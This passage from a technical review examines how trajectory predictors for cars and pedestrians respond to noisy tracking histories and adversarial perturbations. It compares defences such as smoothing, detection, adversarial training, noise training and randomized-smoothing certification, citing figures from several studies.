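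The study did not vary which timesteps were noisy, so it can't show whether errors in the newest positions caused most of the loss in accuracy. In real traffic, where the noisy positions fall in the history depends on how the object moves. If a car is driving out of sensor range, its newest positions come from V2X, and if it has just come into range, its oldest positions do. The example in *Mind the Noise* is the less favourable case, in which the observing car's sensors detect the target for the first 1.5 seconds and V2X supplies the newest 3.5.

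Researchers could separate these cases by testing the same targets twice, with the same ten noisy positions placed at the start of the history in one test and at the end in the other. The software and data for this already exist.

### Histories from real cameras and trackers

Added noise has a known size and pattern, but real perception combines several faults at once. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a test built from recordings of a robot moving among pedestrians indoors. Detection and tracking software extracted the pedestrians' histories from the robot's video, and the researchers projected them onto the ground. They paired each history with the true past and future from overhead cameras, which gave 36,947 pairs, each with 8 observed positions and 12 positions to forecast.

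On average, 37 percent of the observations were invalid, because the person was barely visible or seemed to move faster than 2 metres per second. The histories differed from the true paths by 0.66 metres. (The paper labels this figure a mean squared error but gives it in metres.)

The paper's clearest comparison with clean histories uses simulated first-person views of ETH/UCY. On these, the best existing model, MoFlow, had a minADE over 20 candidates of 0.67 metres, compared with about 0.20 metres in earlier work with clean histories. The simulated histories had errors of 1.2 to 5.7 metres depending on the scene, much larger than those in the robot's histories, so the threefold rise may not hold for real video.

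The first errors published for the robot recordings were too low. *ObsBridge* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the dataset and corrected results, in which BiFlow, the model that Liu and colleagues had proposed, had a minADE of 0.31 metres instead of 0.19. The corrected average still understates the error for pedestrians, because 70 percent of the evaluated tracks belong to the robot itself, whose history comes from its own odometry and is clean. BiFlow's error was 0.20 metres for the robot and 0.57 metres for the pedestrians.

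Wang and colleagues also group the pedestrian errors by the number of observed positions in which the person was visible. Their model, ObsBridge, first estimates the true history from the noisy one, then forecasts from both. The errors are minADE over 20 candidates, in metres.

| Visible positions | Pedestrian tracks | BiFlow | ObsBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 426 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 4 to 7 | 1,525 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
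| 1 to 3 | 969 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Only 15 percent of the pedestrian histories were complete, although ordinary benchmarks treat complete histories as normal. Prediction error was roughly twice as high for histories with at most three visible positions as for complete ones. Missing observations may be only part of the cause, because a person the robot rarely sees is probably at the edge of the image or in a crowd, where measured positions are less accurate and people change course more often.

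The table doesn't show which positions were missing. A pedestrian who has just stepped behind someone and one who has just come into view could both have three visible positions, but only the second pedestrian's current position and velocity are known. The first should be much harder to forecast because the prediction has to be extrapolated from older positions.

ObsBridge also shows that correcting the history improves the forecast by a smaller proportion. In three selected examples, the estimator removed 83 to 88 percent of the error in the history. Over the whole test set, forecasting from recovered histories reduced the ADE of the top-ranked forecast only from 0.98 to 0.94 metres. The full model reached 0.87 metres. It also receives visibility flags and the size of each correction, which indicate how reliable each position is, and uses them when comparing neighbours.

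Like BiFlow, ObsBridge still expresses the future relative to the last observed position, not the recovered one, so it is exposed to errors in that observation in the same way as AgentFormer.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested whether the pattern of errors over time affects trained networks. They used three pedestrian models and street surveillance video from Oxford, with histories from an uncorrected tracker. They trained each model on clean histories, histories with ordinary Gaussian noise, or histories with drifting noise. The table gives minADE over 20 candidates, in metres.

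| Training histories | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Drifting noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Drifting noise gave the lowest error for all three models, though the difference was only 2 centimetres for MART. If both kinds of noise had the same overall size, the results suggest that networks learn how errors at successive timesteps are related, as well as how large the errors are. A network that has seen only jitter can learn to average it out, but averaging doesn't help against an error that lasts for most of the history. The study doesn't report results by timestep.

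### Ordinary noise and optimised perturbations of the same size

In the test on D-Pool by Saadatnejad and colleagues, random noise averaging 20 centimetres caused far fewer collisions than optimised perturbations averaging 4 centimetres. Some of this difference arises because these sizes are averages over all nine input positions. The attack can put almost all its movement into the two newest positions, while noise is spread over all nine. With a constant-velocity predictor, an attack averaging 4.2 centimetres per position and concentrated in this way would move the final forecast position by 4.7 metres, while noise of 20 centimetres per position would move it by 3.5 metres on average. Even a predictor with no learned weaknesses would therefore seem far more sensitive to the attack than to noise.

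Direction explains more of the difference, because noise that moves a forecast by 3.5 metres can move it in any direction, and few directions lead to a neighbour. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (2022) reports a similar result for vehicles. Small random errors made Trajectron++ less accurate, and GRIP++ to a lesser extent, but did not bring either model's forecast close to an attacker's target path.

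When noise and attack have the same size at every position, the gap between their effects depends on how many positions the predictor uses. The table shows how far the final forecast position moves for simple predictors under noise averaging 0.2 metres per position or an attack of up to 0.2 metres per position.

| Predictor | Noise, on average | Attack, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, ETH/UCY | 3.5 m | 5.0 m | 1.4 |
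| Straight line through 8 positions, ETH/UCY | 0.48 m | 1.18 m | 2.4 |
| Straight line through 50 positions, Argoverse 2 | 0.17 m | 1.02 m | 6.1 |

Averaging over more positions makes independent errors cancel, but an attacker can align the errors so that they add up. A model that uses a long history can therefore do well in a noise test and still be easy to attack. Persistent tracking errors fall between these cases because they are partly aligned. Salehi and colleagues didn't attack the five models in their comparison, so it is unknown how much more sensitive current traffic predictors are to attacks than to random noise.

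## Tests of defences and what they reveal

A defence changes either the history a model receives or how the model learns to use it, so testing a defence also provides evidence about where the sensitivity comes from. For example, if retraining the same architecture on noisy histories makes it much less sensitive, the architecture can't have been the whole cause. The strength of such evidence depends on how much accuracy the model loses on clean histories and whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

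### Smoothing the history

Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-order polynomial to the attacked histories and gave D-Pool the positions on the fitted curve. The share of cases with a forecast collision fell from 88.0 to 61.6 percent, or to 72.0 percent when the attack allowed for the smoothing. Without any attack, the share was 7.3 percent, so smoothing removed about a third of the increase caused by the attack in the first case and a fifth in the second. They don't report how smoothing affects forecasts from clean histories.

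The fit smooths least at the end of the history, where the models are most sensitive. D-Pool receives nine positions. A fourth-order polynomial fitted by least squares to nine evenly spaced points keeps 96 percent of a disturbance at the last point, 55 percent at the one before it and 42 percent at the middle one. (These figures follow from the fitting formula and are not in the paper.) The newest position is smoothed least because, as in a live tracker, it has neighbours on only one side.

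When a constant-velocity model extends the last step of the track, smoothing the track first reduces the weight on the last observed position from 13 to 10.8 at the twelfth forecast timestep. If the observed positions have independent noise of standard deviation $s$, smoothing reduces the standard deviation of that forecast from $17.7s$ to $14.1s$.

The polynomial fit doesn't protect this model against an attacker who knows about it. Suppose the attacker moves the nine positions, from newest to oldest, by 20, −20, −10.5, 10.5, 20, 10.5, −10.5, −20 and 20 centimetres. These displacements lie on a fourth-order polynomial, so the fit leaves them unchanged. The two newest positions still move 20 centimetres in opposite directions, and the final forecast position still moves 5 metres. Displacements that don't lie on such a curve can move the final forecast position further, by up to 6.4 metres,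 because the fitted curve overshoots at the end.

The informed attack smoothed its perturbation after every round, so it too was limited to perturbations that pass through the filter. Saadatnejad and colleagues think this restriction explains why it reached only 72 percent. An attack that accounted for the filter without this restriction might have done better.

A stiffer curve would suppress more of the error. A straight line fitted to nine points keeps only 38 percent of a disturbance to the last point, but it also flattens real turns and hides real stops.

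Zhang and colleagues used a simpler filter on vehicle trajectories, replacing each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours in time. Their attacker knew about the filter and computed gradients through it. When they smoothed every Apolloscape history without retraining the models, the error under attack fell by 13 percent but the error on normal histories rose by 28 percent. They attribute the increase to the mismatch between the smoothed histories and the training data.

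The newest position has no later neighbour to average with, and the paper doesn't explain how the software handled it. If the software left that position unchanged, a constant-velocity model's weight on it would fall only from 7 to 5 at the sixth forecast timestep. If the software averaged it with the position before it, a car moving at a steady speed would seem to have halved its speed in the last half second. A retrained network could learn to correct for that, but a network that wasn't retrained would forecast too short a path.

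### Detecting attacked tracks

To avoid smoothing normal tracks, Zhang and colleagues added a detector that flags a track if its acceleration varies too much. The detector caught 88 percent of attacked tracks and wrongly flagged 27 percent of normal ones. Smoothing only the flagged tracks reduced the error under attack by 12 percent but raised the error on normal tracks by 6 percent.

The false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these averages, because real attacks would be rare. If one track in a thousand were an attack, the detector would flag about 300 harmless tracks for each real attack. That might be acceptable if the only response is mild smoothing, but not if the car brakes or ignores the other vehicle.

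A filter can remove some perturbations but not others. In one scene, an attacker varied the speed of a car ahead so that it seemed to brake, and smoothing evened out the variation. In the scene where an attack hid a real lane change, the defence failed because the perturbed path was already smooth. For the false lane change, combining smoothing with retraining reduced the average error to the left from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The automated car would still have braked, but at 6 metres per second squared instead of 12.

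Across the three models, retraining on smoothed and randomly perturbed histories reduced the error under attack by 26 percent but raised the error without an attack by 11 percent. Smoothing worked best on FQA, the model that relies mainly on the last two positions. Random perturbations worked best on Trajectron++, reducing its error under attack by 24 percent.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training computes attacks on the training data and teaches the model to forecast correctly despite them. Saadatnejad and colleagues fine-tuned D-Pool on a mixture of original and attacked histories, with perturbations of up to 3 centimetres. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it with random noise.

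| Fine-tuning | ADE, clean | FDE, clean | Collisions, clean | Collisions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 m | 1.23 m | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Random noise | 0.57 m | 1.23 m | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Attacks | 0.60 m | 1.28 m | 6.5% | 14.7% |

Fine-tuning the model on attacks reduced its collision rate under attack by 60 percent and increased its average displacement error (ADE) on unperturbed inputs by 3 centimetres. The attacker seems to have had access to the fine-tuned model, because the paper illustrates a failed attack on it. Random noise had little effect.

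One likely reason is that the noise was too small to add much error to the network's existing way of forecasting. For a constant-velocity model with D-Pool's final error of 1.23 metres, a random error of up to 3 centimetres in each coordinate of each observed position raises the final error only to about 1.30 metres. Training with this noise therefore does little to move the network away from extrapolation that works well on clean tracks. By contrast, an attacker limited to the same 3 centimetres can move that model's final forecast position by 0.75 metres in whichever direction leads to a collision.

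Random noise also seldom points in a harmful direction. If the forecast responds roughly linearly to the 18 coordinates, a random perturbation shifts it only about a quarter as far along a given direction as the best perturbation of the same total size. Zhang and colleagues found that random perturbations had much larger effects on Trajectron++, but their perturbations could move a position by up to a metre.

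The fine-tuned D-Pool may depend less on the newest position, or it may instead have learned to keep forecasts of different people apart, since collisions also became slightly rarer on clean histories. Repeating the test that adds noise to one position at a time would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports that test only once.

Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on their control-input attack and report a 54 percent gain in robustness. The attack had raised ADE from 1.83 to 3.39 metres, and training lowered the error under attack to 2.54 metres. The reported gain matches the share of the added error that training removed.

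Retraining lowered the miss rate under attack from 44.0 to 36.4 percent, but raised it on clean histories from 28.2 to 35.1 percent. The gap between the two shrank from 15.8 to 1.3 percentage points, and nearly half of that reduction came from poorer performance on clean data. The paper does not state whether the researchers recomputed the attack for the retrained model.

The type of attack used in training also made a difference. When Cao and colleagues trained on the position attack by Zhang and colleagues instead, the clean miss rate rose further, to 37.8 percent, and the error under that attack increased from 2.34 to 2.72 metres. They attribute this to the attack's unrealistic paths. By contrast, adding drivable variations that were not designed to maximise error reduced AgentFormer's clean ADE from 1.83 to 1.69 metres, so training on altered tracks does not always make a model less accurate.

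*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found ways to limit the drawbacks of adversarial training. It tested a small version of AgentFormer, which draws random numbers to produce different forecasts. An attack that removed this randomness while searching was more effective than the alternatives, and training on it gave the most robust model. Adding a separate loss for clean histories improved accuracy with and without an attack, as did adding realistic variations of the training tracks.

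### Training on noise compared with filtering the input

Training on random noise works much better when the noise is large and the test contains the same kind of noise. Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and Forecast-MAE on Argoverse 2 histories with sensing noise and V2X noise, whose standard deviation they drew from between 0.1 and 2 metres. They didn't change the architectures or loss functions. They compared the retrained models with the original models, using a Kalman filter to clean the target's history first.

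| Model and defence | Largest rise in error, 2 m V2X noise | Largest rise in error, 5 m V2X noise | minFDE, 5 m V2X noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo++, Kalman filter | about 2.5 times | about 3 times | 3.0 m |
| DeMo++, retrained | under 1.2 times | under 1.5 times | 1.5 m |
| Forecast-MAE, Kalman filter | about 4 times | about 8 times | 9.8 m |
| Forecast-MAE, retrained | under 1.2 times | under 1.5 times | 1.8 m |

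The increases are relative to each original model's error on clean histories, and minFDE is for the best of six candidates. The retrained models handled even 5-metre noise, which was far greater than the noise used in training.

The filter was at a disadvantage because it was set for position errors of 0.3 metres, whatever the actual noise. With these settings, a filter that has run long enough moves its estimate about halfway to each new position, so about 1.2 metres of independent 2-metre noise remains in its output. If it were set for 2-metre errors, it would move about a tenth of the way, and about half a metre would remain. Salehi and colleagues chose the settings by trying several, but no fixed setting suits every noise level. The comparison is therefore a fairer test of filters with fixed settings than of filtering in general.

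A model that forecasts this well from such noisy positions can't be relying on the newest position alone. With 5-metre noise in each coordinate, that position is off by more than 6 metres on average, and a forecast that started there would carry the whole error. But given the car's speed and heading, the model can move each of the 50 observed positions forward to the present and average them. This reduces independent errors of 5 metres to about 0.7 metres in each coordinate, which is small enough for a final error of 1.5 metres.

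The retrained models therefore probably use many older positions, at least to estimate where the car is now. If so, since the architecture stayed the same, the original models relied on recent positions partly because they were trained on clean data, in which the newest position is nearly always right. The result also suggests that a network can learn to correct an error in the position that sets its coordinate frame.

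Other features of the test could explain some of the accuracy. Some targets had V2X noise in few or none of their positions, none was added to speeds or headings, and the map shows where the lanes are. Salehi and colleagues didn't disturb individual timesteps in the retrained models' input, so nobody has directly measured how the models' dependence on each position changed.

The test also didn't include an attacker or lasting offsets, which averaging can't remove. Salehi and colleagues don't report how the retrained models performed on clean histories. With sensing noise but no V2X noise, the retrained models' errors stayed within about 20 percent of the original models' errors on clean data, so any loss of accuracy on clean data is probably modest.

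### Telling the model how uncertain each position is

Tracking often produces signs that a position is doubtful, such as low detector confidence or several detections that fit the same person. Da Silva Martins and colleagues used these signs to estimate a spread around each position, and gave three pedestrian models both the position and the spread. In principle, a model could then rely on older positions when the newest is uncertain.

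They kept this extra input the same while changing the training, so readers can see how much the input helps by itself. Models trained on clean histories had a minADE between 0.81 and 1.57 metres on real tracker output from Oxford. The table shows the minADE in metres for the alternatives.

| Training or filtering | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training, Kalman-filtered input | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
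| Training on the tracker's own output | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Training with drifting noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Drifting noise and a clean teacher | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

VISTA had the worst result of all after clean training, even though it received the uncertainties. A model can learn what a large uncertainty means only by training on histories with errors. Removing the uncertainties from the input of the noise-trained VISTA raised its error from 0.64 to 0.69 metres. Most of the improvement over clean training therefore came from training with noise.

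The last row adds distillation, with a teacher that forecasts from the clean history. The Kalman filter did better here than in the Argoverse 2 test. For VISTA, the filter came within 5 centimetres of noise training on the Oxford video and matched it on VIRAT, another set of surveillance recordings.

All three models had higher prediction errors when trained on the tracker's output than when trained on simulated drifting noise. The researchers warn that training on tracker output can overfit a model to one tracker's faults. Simulated noise can also vary with each pass through the data, whereas a recorded track always contains the same errors.

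Da Silva Martins and colleagues caution that their test doesn't show how the networks use changes in uncertainty from one timestep to the next. Shuffling the uncertainties among the timesteps of each history would be one way to find out. The comparison doesn't include clean test histories, so it doesn't show whether the method makes predictions worse on clean data. It also doesn't include an attacker, who might defeat the method with a false position that the detector reports with high confidence.

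### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing needs no retraining. The software makes several copies of the history, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the forecasts. With $f$ for the model, $X$ for the history, $\varepsilon_i$ for the noise in copy $i$ and $N$ for the number of copies, the smoothed forecast is

$$g_N(X) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X+\varepsilon_i)$$

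Randomized smoothing averages a model's forecasts over many noisy copies of the input history, but doesn't smooth the history itself. It can't reduce the sensitivity of simple extrapolation. If the forecast is a weighted sum of the observed positions, the noise cancels in the average, so the forecast and its sensitivity to each position are unchanged. Averaging helps only where the model responds unevenly, for instance where a tiny shift in the history switches the forecast from yielding to pulling out. A large benefit is therefore a sign of sensitivity beyond what extrapolation requires.

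Schumann and colleagues tested the method on Trajectron++ and ADAPT using 20 noisy copies, with the noise added either to positions or to the control inputs that produce them. Each smoothed row uses the kind of noise that generally worked better for that model, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 metres. The errors are ADE in metres.

| Model and data | Defence | Clean | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
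|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| | Position noise | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| | Control noise | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| | Position noise | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| | Control noise, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
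| | Control noise | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |

Smoothing had little effect on Trajectron++ on the left turns of L-GAP, as expected if the model's sensitivity there came mostly from extrapolation. On the roundabouts of rounD, smoothing removed over 70 percent of the error caused by the smaller attack. The original model's reaction there was probably confined to narrow regions of the input space, so a little noise was enough to move the input out of them.

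The paper doesn't say whether the researchers recomputed the attacks against the smoothed models. If they reused attacks computed on the original models, these gains may have arisen because the noise disrupted perturbations designed for exact inputs. An attacker who optimised against the average might then do more damage. This uncertainty matters less for the L-GAP result with Trajectron++, where the attack worked almost as well with the defence as without it.

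Without an attack, smoothing roughly tripled the error of Trajectron++ on rounD, although according to the paper's abstract it doesn't compromise accuracy in such cases. With control noise in training as well, the defence reduced the error under the smaller attack by 4.5 metres and raised the error without an attack by 0.26 metres. Given these changes, it would lower the average error only if attacks made up more than about 5 percent of cases, though a designer might accept a higher average error to avoid rare, very large errors.

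The wrong kind or amount of noise can increase prediction error. Position noise of 0.25 metres nearly tripled ADAPT's error on clean rounD data, from 0.537 to 1.504 metres. Adding control noise equivalent to 1 metre to Trajectron++ without retraining it doubled its error under the smaller rounD attack, to 10.6 metres.

### Guarantees against any attack of a given size

Bahari and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to pedestrian models in 2024 to guarantee a limit on how far a forecast can move. One version takes the median, instead of the mean, of forecasts made from noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the total perturbation has size at most $R$, the median must stay between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts. When $R$ equals $\sigma$, these are about the 16th and 84th percentiles. The bound holds for any attack of that size, even if the attacker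 knows the defence.

A guarantee of this kind can still allow a large change. For a constant-velocity model, the bound on each coordinate of the twelfth forecast position is $17.7R$ in either direction at any noise level. An attack could move the forecast exactly as far without the defence. Bahari and colleagues add a denoising filter before the model to tighten the bounds. Adding more noise can also tighten them for a neural network, but it makes the forecasts less accurate.

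In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues certify something looser, that a forecast will stay within a chosen distance of the true path. They run the model on many noisy histories and count how often it meets this limit. If $p$ is a cautious estimate of that share, the certified perturbation size is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For one pedestrian in the Hotel scene, they required practically all of a model's forecasts to have an ADE below 2 metres. Trajectron++ and MID earned a certified size of 0.73 metres, while AgentFormer and MemoNet earned none. But 0.73 is almost the most that the test could award with 1,000 noisy histories and noise of 0.3 metres, so it doesn't show where the first two models would fail.

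Smoothing's effect on clean accuracy varied widely. With noise of 1 metre, MemoNet's minADE over 20 candidates rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, while Trajectron++ improved slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26. With noise of 0.1 metres, AgentFormer's error halved, from 0.28 to 0.14 metres. The researchers attribute such gains to how they group the forecasts. The smoothed model takes its 20 candidates from 200,000 forecasts, whereas the original produces 20.

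The result for Trajectron++ is surprising because noise of 1 metre would give the endpoint of a constant-velocity forecast a standard deviation of nearly 18 metres. The model may have learned to ignore such noise. But it also takes velocities as input, and the paper doesn't report whether the software recalculated them from the noisy positions. If it didn't, the model still received accurate velocities, and the test is weak evidence of how it handles errors in both positions and velocities.

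A car could not compute these certificates on the road, because the method needs the path the pedestrian later took, both to compare with each forecast and to choose the best of the 20 candidates. Engineers could use the method to compare models on recorded data, but a planner would still have to choose which forecast to use.
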